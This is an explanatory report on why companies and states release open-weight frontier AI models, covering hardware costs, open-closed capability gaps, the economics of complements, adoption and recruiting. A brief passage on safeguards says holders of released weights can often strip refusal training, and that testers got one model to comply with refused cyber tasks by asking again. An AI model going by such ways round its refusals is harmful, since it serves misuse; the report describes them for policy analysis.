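# Why firms and states release frontier AI model weights, and what this means for safety agreements

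## What does releasing a model's weights involve?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Well-known open-weight models include Meta's Llama 2 (July 2023), DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (July 2026). Developers of closed models keep the weights private, and customers can use these models only through servers run by the developer or a partner. The strongest publicly available models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are closed.

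Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its day, is very expensive. A developer that publishes the weights gives the finished model to customers and rivals. Several large companies do so anyway, and some governments encourage them. Their reasons matter for safety as well as business, because nobody can take published weights back. Two states might agree to keep a dangerous capability out of general circulation, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm, chiefly through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or escape from human control. If a company in a third state then released a model with that capability, it could undo much of their agreement.

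### What is in the download

A language model writes by repeatedly computing which fragment of text (a "token") should come next, and its weights are the numbers used in that computation. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) explains that a programmer can read ordinary source code line by line, while someone who opens K3's files finds only enormous tables of numbers.

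People can change those numbers without understanding them. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model by training it further on new examples, which costs far less than training a model from the start. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so that a small model acquires some of a large one's ability. DeepSeek published R1 with 671 billion parameters (the usual word for weights when counting them), along with six distilled versions of between 1.5 and 70 billion, according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Distillation needs only outputs, so a rival can also attempt it on a closed model, but the provider can watch for this and cut off the rival's access.

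The provider can do that under hosted access, where users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) and the weights never leave the server. Open-weight developers usually sell hosted access as well. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, a further-trained successor to K3, was at first available only through hosted access. In late October, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) noted that "open-weight" so far described an intention. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, which is the date *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses.

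Companies and journalists often call all such models "open source", though the term implies more than released weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds them, reserves the term for models released with their training data and code, so that others can replicate them. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, qualify. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because they come with much of their data but not all. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases. None supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. Outsiders who run or alter K3 therefore have no way to rebuild it or check what went into it.

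The weights also come with a licence, and the terms vary. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute a model provided they keep the legal notice. Other developers write their own conditions. By Lambert's account, a company that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it passes a $20 million threshold, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 requires a security review of companies above $10 billion. Meta's licences add an acceptable use policy. Lambert says courts have not tested many of these terms. They probably constrain a cloud company with revenue and lawyers the most, and hardly constrain an anonymous user with a copy on a private machine.

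### What the developer gives up

Hosted models have two kinds of safeguards. The provider runs some outside the model, by logging requests, using classifiers to flag or block harmful ones, and banning abusive users. Others are in the weights themselves, mainly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that monitoring, classifiers and bans work only where the developer controls access. They therefore do not apply to a copy on someone else's computer. AISI adds that refusal training remains in the released weights, but whoever holds them can often reverse it easily. AISI did not need to reverse it in its own tests, because when DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a cybersecurity task, asking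 again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

Releasing weights also makes updates optional. A provider that finds a flaw in a hosted model can correct it for every user at once or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies and any versions other people have fine-tuned keep working, and nobody has to replace them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai, when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

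Many users want the provider to lose this control. The benefits of open weights, according to AISI, include that a provider cannot change or retire the model a customer has built on, and that private data never goes back to the provider. A hospital or bank can therefore rely on keeping its model, although the same permanence worries security agencies. Some safety research also requires the weights.

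A developer can publish a withheld model later, but it cannot take back weights it has released. Tests before release measure the model as it stands, so they can miss what people could later get it to do with fine-tuning and better tools. AISI says its own results probably slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because its testers did not try to optimise the models.

### What the public does not get

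The right to download a model is of little use without a machine to run it on. Kimi K3's files come to about 1.56 terabytes. At four bits, or half a byte, each, its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, but some parts are stored at higher precision, which accounts for the rest. Because Moonshot already stores most of the weights at four bits, users cannot shrink the model much further without making it perform worse.

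All the weights have to sit in fast memory. K3 is a "mixture of experts" model with 896 subnetworks. Each token passes through only 16 of them plus some shared parts, which together contain about 104 billion weights. This greatly reduces computation but doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use a different 16. 爱范儿 calculated that 25 Mac mini computers, each with the maximum 64 gigabytes of memory, could only just hold the weights, and that the slow links between them would still be a problem. Moonshot did not publish small distilled versions of K3 like those that let hobbyists run "DeepSeek" at home in 2025.

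In practice, running Kimi K3 requires at least one powerful server. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lists eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips as the easiest option. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, presumably for serving many users. 快刀青衣 estimates that the hardware for a 64-accelerator setup would cost over 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. 字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026) assumes a higher price per chip and estimates 25.6 million yuan for the chips alone.

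Renting costs far less up front. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older Nvidia H100 chips at $64 an hour. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for its hosted version, so $64 buys about 4.3 million. Counting only output, a rented cluster must produce about 1,200 tokens a second without pause to match Moonshot's price. That is more text than an individual can use, though a large company might need it.

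The direct beneficiaries are therefore cloud providers, companies that specialise in running models for others, and businesses with their own data centres. Most other users run K3 on someone else's server, where the host can still monitor use and refuse requests. But each host sets its own rules, and a user who dislikes all of them can rent chips and run K3 themselves.

K3 is also among the larger released models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs at least sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, according to 字母榜, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with about 753 billion, needs eight. The hardware needed for a given level of ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises the research group's August 2025 analysis, which found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that pattern holds, hardware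 costs will delay wide access to K3's level of ability by about a year.

### Who releases models

| Developer | Country | Open-weight release | Terms or extent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 (July 2026), K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | K3: own licence, with a $20 million threshold for companies selling access | Lambert; Raschka |
| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro (April 2026) | MIT | 字母榜 |
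| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | MIT for GLM-5.2; own licence for GLM-5.3 | Lambert |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.5 (February 2026) | Apache 2.0 for the Qwen series | Lambert |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron series | Includes much of the training data | Lambert |
| Amazon | US | Ergo (December 2026) | Highest-scoring US open-weight model | Raschka |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Lambert |
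| Google | US | Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Lambert |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark Open | Own licence, with a $20 million threshold and a use policy | Lambert |

The French company Mistral was early to release weights, with Mistral 7B and Mixtral in 2023. OpenAI and Google appear in the table even though they don't release the weights of their leading models, so a firm's inclusion is little indication of whether it releases the weights of its best models.

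Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The four 2026 releases on Lambert's timeline of key models, which ends in August, all come from Z.ai or Moonshot. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with a score of 337. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, led the American open-weight models with 323. Raschka equates the difference to about three months of progress.

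### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the score of K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 93 days before December 3, so K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. Ergo was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

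How far open-weight models lag behind depends on when the lag is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. At launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Averaging over time smooths out these jumps. Epoch AI, using its own index that combines many benchmarks, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

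The gap between open and closed models depends even more on the ability being tested. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The low end came from 70 short tasks that test particular skills, where GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The high end came from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On one of these, a 32-step intrusion that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

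K3.1 Pro came out after both estimates. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model from June 2026. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, roughly five months later, so the earlier range still holds.

A model a few months behind the leading models can score less than half as well if they have recently made a large jump. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported on a joint US and British test in July in which K3 scored 32.2% and the top US models averaged 76.2%. Closed models had made some of their largest jumps in cyberattack ability only that spring.

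The measured lag also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. A model can score higher on a public test because its developers tuned it to the test or because the questions leaked into its training data. If this happens more with open-weight models, the headline indexes understate their lag. The analysis covers an earlier generation of models, so its figures indicate the direction of the error more reliably than its current size.

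All of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka points out that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, open-weight models are further behind the best existing model than any of the estimates shows.

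## How can a firm profit from giving a model away?

A firm can profit from a free model if it sells something people need in order to use it. Economists call products complements when people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Cheaper flights to Miami, for example, fill more hotel rooms there. The programmer Joel Spolsky applied this idea to software in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog Joel on Software. He argued that a company does best when its complements sell at the "commodity price", the low price that results when many competitors offer indistinguishable goods. On his account, a company therefore tries to commoditise its complements by making them so widely available that no seller can charge much above cost.

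Spolsky explained why large public companies were paying programmers to write software that anyone could copy. IBM, for instance, was becoming a consulting company, and businesses hire consultants to install and adapt software. Cheaper software increased demand for consultants, so IBM spent millions on open-source programs.

The main complement of an AI model is computing, since even a free model needs chips to run on.

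### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose an AI task costs the customer a model fee of 8 plus a computing fee of 2, and the number of tasks customers buy is 1,000 divided by the total price. Companies that sell computing make a profit of 1 on each task. Then someone releases an equally good model for free.

| | Model fee of 8 | Free model |
|---|---|---|
| Total price per task | 10 | 2 |
| Tasks bought | 100 | 500 |
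| Revenue from model fees | 800 | 0 |
| Revenue from computing | 200 | 1,000 |
| Profit from computing | 100 | 500 |

Customers spend 1,000 in both cases, but when the model is free, all of it goes to the companies that sell computing. Their combined profit rises by 400. A firm with a share *s* of the computing market gains 400*s*, so a release that costs 100 is profitable only if *s* is more than a quarter. A firm with 40% of the market gains 160, or 60 after the cost of the release, while a firm with 10% gains 40 and so loses 60 overall. A firm that relies on the model fee loses 800 in revenue.

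Rivals in the computing market benefit too. When the firm with 40% pays for the release, its competitors gain 240 between them and pay nothing. A firm with a small share therefore has little reason to pay for a release and good reason to wait for someone else's. The benefit can spread quickly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all offering OpenAI's gpt-oss models on their clouds within days, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Jumps on OpenAI's gpt-oss Open-Weight AI Model Bandwagon* (2025).

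The one-quarter threshold depends on the assumptions. If the free model raised demand only to 200 tasks, computing profit would rise by 100, and a firm would need the whole market just to break even. A second free model of the same quality would add almost nothing, because the price would already have fallen. A firm that had already trained the model for its own use would count only the extra cost of releasing it. If that cost were 10, the firm would profit with any market share above 2.5%.

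Some firms sell both models and computing. A firm with half the computing market gains 200 from the release and pays 100 for it, so it profits only if it loses less than 100 in model fees, or an eighth of the total. This may help explain why Google releases its Gemma models but not its leading ones, since a smaller free model takes less business from the paid one.

### What each firm sells

Nvidia is the clearest case, because it sells the chips on which most AI models run. Bryan Catanzaro, one of the vice presidents in charge of its Nemotron models, told Lambert in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* (January 2026) that releasing them is "actually a business decision", not charity. Whenever AI grows, Nvidia has a chance to sell more. But Catanzaro put another reason first. Nvidia has to plan years of chip design around questions such as how precisely to store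 numbers and which model structures to speed up. Customers who paid a lot to find the answers keep them secret, so Nvidia trains its own models to find out. Because it would bear much of the training cost even if it released nothing, it needs a smaller share of the market for a release to pay.

Nvidia's spending on open models is large even for a company of its size. *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* (The Decoder) reports that it plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, citing a company filing and executives' interviews with WIRED. *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage* (Liang, 2026) adds that Nvidia paid $6 billion to license technology from the AI company Poolside and hire about 100 of its engineers.

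Nvidia also wants more customers so that it depends less on a few big ones. Three direct customers supplied 54% of its revenue in the quarter ending in April 2026 (鲍奕龙, 2026, *英伟达开源战略升级*). Some of these may be distributors or server makers that resell to others, but closed models still concentrate demand in a few laboratories and cloud companies, and Amazon and Google design their own chips. If thousands of companies ran different models, a single custom chip would serve them less well, which would give Nvidia's general-purpose chips an advantage.

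Nvidia pays to develop free models even though good ones from China already exist. One reason is that it may not always be able to support the Chinese models. Constellation Research's *Nvidia Nemotron* quotes a warning in Nvidia's annual report that the US government was considering limits on the company's support for products built on Chinese open models. Another reason is that Chinese developers may move to Chinese chips. The Decoder cites reports of a DeepSeek model trained entirely on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. Nvidia optimises its Nemotron models for its own hardware, so people who adopt them have a reason to keep buying from Nvidia.

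Free models can look like bad news for a chip seller. In January 2025, investors briefly cut Nvidia's market value by more than half a trillion dollars after DeepSeek released models that seemed to need much less hardware. Those releases reduced both the model fee and the amount of computing per task. In the worked example, halving the computing fee once the model is free would double the number of tasks and leave spending on computing unchanged. If the number of tasks less than doubled, spending would fall and chip sellers would lose.

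Alibaba and Google sell cloud services, renting out computing and related software. The analyst firm RedMonk, in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, argues that both have developed models more aggressively than Amazon and Microsoft partly to bring customers to their clouds. Customers can take a free model to another cloud, but licences can limit this. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the permissive Apache licence, but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Few customers can run the larger model on their own machines, so without those restrictions rival clouds would have the most to gain from hosting it. Moonshot requires large hosts of Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement, which could also limit what other clouds gain.

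IBM sells consulting and business software. It also releases Granite, a family of small models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which companies can run on their own premises for specific jobs. RedMonk notes that a client who builds on Granite has a closer tie to IBM than one who uses another company's model. IBM can therefore gain from a model that would earn little by itself. Small models also cost much less to train than Kimi K3.

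### Meta and the supplier above it

Meta fits the example less well because it earns its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram and did not sell computing when it began releasing its Llama models. It mainly wanted to use AI without depending on another company's model. *Laws of Tech*, an essay that builds on Spolsky's, describes this side of the strategy, in which a company encourages enough competition in a neighbouring layer of the industry to prevent a monopolist from emerging there.

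Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave similar reasons in a July 2024 open letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that Apple's control of the iPhone, including its fees and rules, had limited what Meta could build. Meta therefore wanted to be sure it would always have the best AI technology without depending on a competitor's closed system. He argued that Meta's business did not rely on selling access to models, so releasing Llama would not undercut its revenue the way it would for a closed developer. He also expected competitors to have models of similar quality anyway, so Meta would not give up much of a lead.

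These reasons better explain why Meta would build a model than why it would release one, since a company that keeps its own model private also avoids relying on an outside supplier. Zuckerberg argued that Llama would stay competitive only if other companies built tools for it, made it more efficient and adapted chips to it, which they would not do for a model that only Meta used. In the letter, he cited Meta's publication of its data-centre designs as a precedent. Suppliers had standardised on those designs, which he said had saved Meta billions of dollars.

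Zuckerberg also argued in the letter that open models would benefit others. Developers could adapt a model to their needs, keep their data private and run the model cheaply, he said, and outside scrutiny would make open models safer. Meta held this position in 2024, before it launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

### Garman's objection

Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), doubted that firms would keep giving models away. "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," he told analysts in December 2025, according to RedMonk. theCUBE Research's *Matt Garman’s AMA Reveals Insights Missing from his re:Invent 2025 Keynote* reports that Garman saw only a limited business model for open-weight models and thought that someone would eventually have to charge. AWS would not keep subsidising models indefinitely unless they let it offer customers something distinctive.

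A firm can recover the billions spent on a model through another product. RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model", which concedes part of Garman's point. The tactic works for Nvidia because it sells chips. It helps much less when a start-up's only product is the model, although the start-up can still earn something by hosting it. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that, even for firms that release models, the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs, so most of the reward would have to come later.

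AWS also had less reason than most to pay for a model, because it could host other companies' models. Its Bedrock service already offered 18 open-weight models from companies including Google, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, according to Forrester's *What We Saw At AWS re:Invent 2025*. Garman's remark is what we would expect from the worked example, since AWS was already getting the benefit for free.

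A year later, Amazon released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Amazon (2026) said that customers had asked for the control that open weights give them. Its own products probably stand to gain too. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips and that it was unclear how easily other companies could run it at first. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes a "Turbo" mode, still in limited preview, that uses Amazon's newest chips to produce 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the standard service. AWS's CEO, Garman, said in 2025 that AWS did not sell hardware (Constellation Research, *AWS CEO Garman on hardware ambitions, Trainium demand, AI and jobs*), so customers who want the higher speed will presumably have to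 rent it from Amazon.

In the worked example, *s* should therefore measure the firm's share of the extra tasks that the free model creates, which matters more than its share of the whole computing market. By designing a model to run best on its own chips, a firm can win more of those tasks than its market share would suggest. Amazon gives away the weights and charges for the fastest way to use them, so Ergo doesn't show that Garman was wrong.

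### Enlarging a market or harming a rival

Releasing a model can enlarge one firm's market and take revenue from another, and a firm may want either result. In the worked example, computing companies gain 400 in profit while the model seller loses 800 in revenue. A firm with 10% of the computing market would lose 60 on the release. It might still go ahead if it valued the damage to the model seller at more than 60.

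Doubters read Meta's strategy this way. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported their view that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a powerful free model. Zuckerberg's letter is compatible with that view, since a company that fears depending on a supplier also benefits when the supplier has less power to raise prices. But weakening OpenAI's hold on the market need not have been a goal in itself.

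The kind of model a firm releases suggests something about its motive. A firm that wants to enlarge its market has reason to release models for uses that nobody serves well, while a firm that wants to hurt a rival will release a close substitute for the rival's main product. Nvidia has released models for robotics, climate modelling and protein folding, where the leading laboratories sell little. It also has a reason not to harm OpenAI and Anthropic too badly, because they use a lot of computing power. But its general-purpose Nemotron models compete with theirs, and Nvidia would benefit if large buyers had less bargaining power.

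A model's licence is also evidence of why a firm released it. A cloud company that wants more business for itself will try to stop rival clouds from selling its model, while a company that mainly wants to undercut a competitor will let everyone sell it, because each additional host pushes the price down. Alibaba's restrictions on its largest Qwen model therefore suggest that it wants the revenue from hosting it.

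A third kind of evidence is what a firm does after its rival has weakened. A seller that cuts prices to drive out a competitor usually plans to raise them again. A developer cannot start charging for weights that people already have, but it can withhold the weights of its next model. If it did so soon after a rival gave up, the earlier release was more likely meant to harm that rival, although rising training costs could lead to the same decision.

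Internal forecasts made before a release would be better evidence than any of these, because the theory of complements can explain almost any release afterwards. Spolsky, for example, explained that Netscape gave away its web browser in the 1990s to sell more server software, but admitted that its managers had probably not understood this strategy and had simply gone along with their programmers. Business interests predict firms' public positions fairly well, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, with chip sellers favouring open weights and closed laboratories more sceptical. Yet Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed an industry letter supporting open weights in July 2026.

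## What do developers gain in adoption, standards and talent?

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese start-ups, release their best models but sell neither chips nor consulting, so complements explain little about why they release them. They could gain if people got used to building on their models, or if openness helped them recruit. They also trail the leading American laboratories, have fewer advanced chips and face distrust abroad. Releasing weights can make each of these problems less damaging.

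### Building on someone else's model

A model becomes more useful as people build on it, which is why Zuckerberg wanted other companies to make tools and adapt chips for Llama. Researchers also publish results that others want to compare with their own, and many people share fine-tuned versions. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) examined 1,981 American and Chinese models from a public leaderboard. Only 189 were official releases, and the other 1,792 were adaptations made by other people at no cost to the original developers.

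Alibaba has encouraged this kind of work for years. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how the company expanded Qwen into a family of models of many sizes, for many tasks, which other developers reuse as components. A customer can start with a Qwen model that fits on a laptop and later move to a larger one that needs a server. theCUBE Research expects this range to give Alibaba more lasting influence than a firm gets from releasing only very large models, which mainly attract attention and API customers. By August 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosted 151,448 models derived from Qwen. That was 4.7 times as many as from Meta's Llama, and people were adding about 200 a day, according to figures that Constellation Research quotes.

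Different models do better on other measures of adoption. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face and also used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach hundreds of hosted models through one API. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the models that researchers choose for their papers.

| What the measure counts | Leader | Comparison | Source |
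|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads up to March 2026 | Qwen, 942 million | Llama, 476 million | Lambert and Brand |
| New derivatives on Hugging Face, February 2026 | Qwen, 69% | Llama, 11% | Lambert and Brand |
| Open-weight models in papers that use a single model family | Qwen, 50% | All Chinese models, 61% | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek, 31% | Xiaomi, 27% | Lambert and Brand |

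Qwen leads on downloads largely because of its small models. Six of them had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot. DeepSeek does better where people pay to run large models. Moonshot's Kimi is far behind Qwen in downloads of weights, but Fortune (2026) reports that people downloaded its app more than 930,000 times in the week after K3's release, three times as often as the week before.

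Download counts are a crude measure of adoption. Hugging Face registers a download whenever software requests a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 30 downloads a month, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves thousands of employees adds one. Companies' own totals can also be much higher than independent ones. Alibaba told Fortune that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, over three times what Lambert and Brand counted for its whole history up to March. Alibaba may be including downloads from other platforms, such as its own ModelScope.

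A firm's models can become a standard even if it doesn't release its best one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Google keeps its leading models closed, yet about a tenth of new derivatives are based on its Gemma models. A firm probably needs to keep releasing new models, though, because users can leave.

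### How easily users switch

An opinion article in Fortune predicts that open models will win as Linux did on servers and Android on phones. An operating system keeps its users partly because programs written for it don't run on others. People choose a phone for its apps, and programmers write apps for the phones people have. Language models have much less of this lock-in. They take in and return text, so a request written for one model usually works on another, though less well. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* finds that developers on OpenRouter choose a model that is good enough for each task rather than defaulting to the most prestigious one.

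Switching models still takes work. Companies adapt their prompts to one model, build tools around it and test the results. Fine-tuning doesn't carry over either, because it changes the weights of one particular model. A company that kept its training examples can repeat the fine-tuning on another model, but has to pay for it again. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that some start-ups have spent months writing code, prompts and internal tools around particular Chinese models.

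Whether this keeps a customer from leaving depends on how much switching would save. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a month for a closed model and would need $300,000 of engineering to replace it. An open model that is 60% cheaper saves $60,000 a month, so the company recovers its costs in five months. If another open model then appears that is 10% cheaper still, and switching costs the same again, the company would save only $4,000 a month and need more than six years to recover its costs. Lock-in of this size protects a model from rivals that are slightly better or cheaper, but not from those that are much better or cheaper.

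Customers have switched quickly when the savings were large. 许 reports in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026. The article also says that the number of customers using Z.ai's GLM-5.2 through the software company Vercel grew about 80-fold in the first full week after the model's release.

Llama's decline suggests that people who fine-tune a model stay with it longer than those who only send it requests. In January 2025, Meta's models handled 37% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter. A year later, none of them was among the ten most-used open models, the only ones for which Lambert and Brand had data. Llama's share of new derivatives fell more slowly, from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, even though Meta had released few models in the meantime.

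Developers without an established following for their open-weight models can also win users. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, soon had more downloads than everything from Mistral, which had been releasing weights since 2023.

### What the rise from 4.5% to 63% counts

RedMonk cites an unnamed report that Chinese open-weight models' share of enterprise tokens on OpenRouter grew from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026, but the two numbers appear to come from separate reports. Park (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token*, traces the 4.5% to a CNBC investigation published on July 7, 2026. That 4.5% is the average share of US companies' OpenRouter tokens that went to Chinese models in the first half of 2025. In CNBC's data, the share had stayed above 30% every week since early February 2026 and peaked at 46%.

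The 63% covers only the first week of July and is an estimate that eWeek attributes to the financial website GuruFocus. Bloomberg's figure later that month was about 60%. Another report had the share peaking at 46% at almost the same time, so either the share jumped within days or, also possibly, the reports counted differently. Treating the 46% and 63% as one series may therefore exaggerate the growth, although CNBC's figures alone show a tenfold rise.

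Both numbers are for Chinese models, some of which are closed, and cover only US companies that use OpenRouter. Those companies chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably change models more readily than most. The tokens also come from hosted models, which most of these customers could use without downloading any weights.

Cheap models look more important when usage is measured in tokens rather than spending. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that open-weight models from all countries handled 31% of the platform's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in late November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, which implies customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for them. Much of the growth came from AI agents, which reread their instructions and earlier work at every step. In October, the average agent request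 contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's, so a few companies running agents on a cheap model can greatly shift the token share.

Data from other platforms confirm that open models are growing, but not that most businesses use them. At Vercel, which runs a service similar to OpenRouter, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 28% to 62% between late June and late August 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Ramp, which tracks its customers' spending, found a much smaller change. Among its customers that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that host open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, Fortune reports. Ramp's measure excludes companies that run models on their own machines, and it counts every paying company equally, however much it uses the models.

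### Recruiting researchers

In July 2024, Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and the hedge fund that first paid for it, told 暗涌 (Waves), a publication of the Chinese outlet 36Kr, that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology is changing fast. He said OpenAI's closed models would not stop others from catching up. He therefore saw DeepSeek's lasting value as its team and what the team had learned. He thought the company lost little by publishing papers and releasing models, while engineers found it rewarding when others followed their work. He called open source more a cultural act than a commercial one, and said it made a company attractive to work for.

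Employers have an interest in saying such things, but some evidence from other fields supports Liang. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers that individual biologists had received. Employers that let scientists publish offered lower salaries, which suggests that many scientists will accept less pay to be able to publish. Later research by Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach found that the value PhD students place on publishing varies widely. In AI, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some research for competitive reasons. A former employee told the newspaper that being unable to publish could end a researcher's career.

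All of this concerns publishing papers, which a firm can do without releasing weights. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, keeps its leading models closed, yet Hugging Face lists it among the organisations whose papers are most popular on its site. Researchers also care about things other than openness, and OpenAI and Anthropic recruit very successfully with closed models. Meta was the best-known American advocate of open weights when it reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join in 2025, so Llama's reputation was evidently not enough to attract them.

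Releasing weights helps a little-known firm more than a well-known one, because outsiders can test its claims for themselves. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese start-ups how an open release could help them find investment and talent. A firm that wants such attention needs to release a model close to its best. Once it is well known, papers and smaller models may be enough to keep its researchers happy.

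### Catching up with the leaders

A developer that trails the leaders gives up less revenue by releasing its model, because customers pay a premium for the best models. Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens in the summer of 2026 but roughly half of the spending, according to an opinion article in Fortune. A developer whose closed model is several months behind can't charge such prices and has to compete with free models. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* notes that Moonshot and Baidu both moved from mostly closed to open releases in the first half of 2025. This fits the explanation, since DeepSeek had just made a strong model free.

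A shortage of chips makes openness even more attractive. Every chip that serves customers is unavailable for training the next model, and US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese firms can buy. After K3's release, Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions because demand had almost used up its capacity. Once the weights are public, cloud companies can serve the model on chips that Moonshot could not have bought. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) compares this kind of release to outsourcing, since other firms take over part of the work of turning a model into a service. Many firms are willing to do this work. By late 2026, 131 companies were running models for OpenRouter's customers, up from 78 a year earlier.

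Openness also helps a developer whose customers don't trust it or its government. A US company may refuse to send private data to a server in China but accept the same model on an American server. Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called the model "fast and cheap", according to eWeek. Customers can also test a downloaded model as much as they like before they use it. Tests may reveal political censorship or a tendency to write insecure code, but they can't rule out hidden behaviour, since the weights are unreadable. Self-hosting therefore reduces the risk to data more than the risk of a flawed model.

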